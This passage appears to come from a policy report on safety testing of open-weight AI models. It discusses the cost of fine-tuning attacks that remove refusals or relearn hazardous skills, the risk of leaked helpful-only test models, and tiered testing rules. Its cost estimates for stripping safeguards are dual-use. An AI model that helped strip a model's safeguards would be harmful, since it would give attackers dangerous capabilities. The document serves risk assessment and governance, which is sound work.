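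A single relearning run is cheap. Casper and colleagues suggest that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Trying five settings three times each on the largest protein model would cost about $1,200 at the upper estimate. Larger models cost more, though some use only part of their parameters for each token, such as Inkling, which uses 41 billion of its 975 billion. Training Inkling on the 305 million tokens from the *Deep Ignorance* experiment would take about 75 exaFLOPs and cost about $250 at the protein study's prices. A real run would probably be less efficient, and a model of that size might need more text to recover a skill. The unfiltered comparison model is still the largest expense.

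### The danger of the test model itself

Fine-tuning for a test creates a model that would be more dangerous than the released one if it leaked. OpenAI requires strict security measures for outside access even to helpful-only models.

How much danger the theft of a fine-tuned model adds depends on what the training contributed. A thief who steals a closed model's ordinary weights can remove the refusals for perhaps a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, so stealing a helpful-only version saves little. Stealing a version trained on expert weapons data could save months of work. An employee with access to any helpful-only model, however, can ask it for dangerous help without retraining anything.

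Once an open-weight model is released, anyone can make a helpful-only version of it. The developer's own helpful-only copy therefore adds danger mainly before release, or if the company decides not to release the model because of the test results. A version trained on private expert data stays more dangerous than what most outsiders could make. Companies can limit the risk by letting few people use the test model, logging their requests, and deleting it when they no longer need it for repeat tests. They can also train on harmless tasks that need similar skills, although the score then predicts performance on dangerous tasks less reliably.

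These are reasonable arguments against asking every developer to maximise every dangerous skill, but they are much weaker arguments against removing refusals, because an attacker with the same weights could easily reproduce the resulting model.

### The burden on small developers

Small companies can more easily afford to remove a model's refusals than to run the tests afterwards. METR allowed up to $2 million for each evaluation, at least 4,000 times what it cost to remove Kimi K2.5's refusals. A start-up may also have no biologists or security specialists, and no safe place to keep hazardous training data.

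Shared tools can make this testing easier. Dombrowski and colleagues tried their safety-gap software on Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, then published it for others to use. According to *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines offers a hosted fine-tuning service and plans safety grants for researchers who want to use it. Shared facilities would be especially useful for biology, where expert time and secure data are harder to obtain than computing power.

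The greater risk to small developers is a rule that covers too many models. Outsiders have made thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards disabled, according to Casper and colleagues, and many more people adapt models for ordinary purposes. Requiring all of them to run a full set of weapons tests would be very expensive for researchers and hobbyists, and people acting in bad faith would ignore the rule. A sensible rule would let someone who makes a minor change rely on the original developer's tests, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-safeguard.

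### Varying the requirement by capability and release

Tse and colleagues, who work at the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, propose different levels of testing for open-weight models. The level depends on how a model compares with the best closed ones:

| Open-weight model's ability | Proposed requirement |
|---|---|
| Above the closed frontier | The most intensive tests, an outside audit and continuous monitoring |
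| Level with it | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below it | Simplified tests and self-governance |

They also consider worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning necessary for open-weight releases. For a model well below the frontier, this could reasonably mean removing the refusals and repeating a few tests. The proposal is notable because it would also apply to Z.AI, which publishes some of the strongest open-weight models.

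It is sensible to spend the most on testing the models most likely to cause new harm, but the closed frontier is a poor baseline because it moves every few months. OpenAI already rates one closed model Critical for cybersecurity, and an open model could be well below that level and still be able to attack real companies. If requirements depended only on how the open model ranked against closed ones, it would get lighter tests because another company had released something more dangerous. Requirements should therefore also depend on absolute thresholds, and the framework by Tse and colleagues does include separate limits for unacceptable risk.

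A regulator also has to know how capable a model is before choosing the level of testing. If the released version refuses many questions, its scores could put the model in too low a group. Removing the refusals first would usually give a better estimate for little money. The developer could then stop if the helpful-only score is far below the danger threshold, or go on to task-specific fine-tuning if it is close. This approach still carries some risk, because a model that starts far below a high score can reach it with enough training, as K3 did.

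Grouping models by size would soon go out of date, though it would be simpler. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach OpenAI's High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A small model is also easier for an attacker to retrain.

The type of release is a better basis for deciding who has to fine-tune, because it determines who else can retrain the model. Developers that publish weights expose a model to all four groups of attackers. A company with a hosted fine-tuning service can at least monitor how customers use it and withdraw access. A company without such a service mainly has to worry about theft.

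Companies can also move between these types in stages. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before offering wider access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety tests. Each stage gives the developer evidence about how people use the model, with less work than simulating every attacker. But misusers may behave well while the company is watching, so a trial period with no observed misuse can't replace a fine-tuning test before the weights become public.

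Rules of this kind need a way to move a model to stricter tests when it changes. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected abilities after any material change in training data, post-training, design, tools or type of release. Under that rule, Moonshot could not have relied on K3's scores for K3.1 Pro, and a company that published a previously closed model would have to test it as an open one. The developer would still decide what counts as material, which could permit the same gradual increases that the EU code's exemption for similarly safe models may allow. Requiring a full retest after a set number of releases, even if each change looked minor, would limit how far those increases could go.
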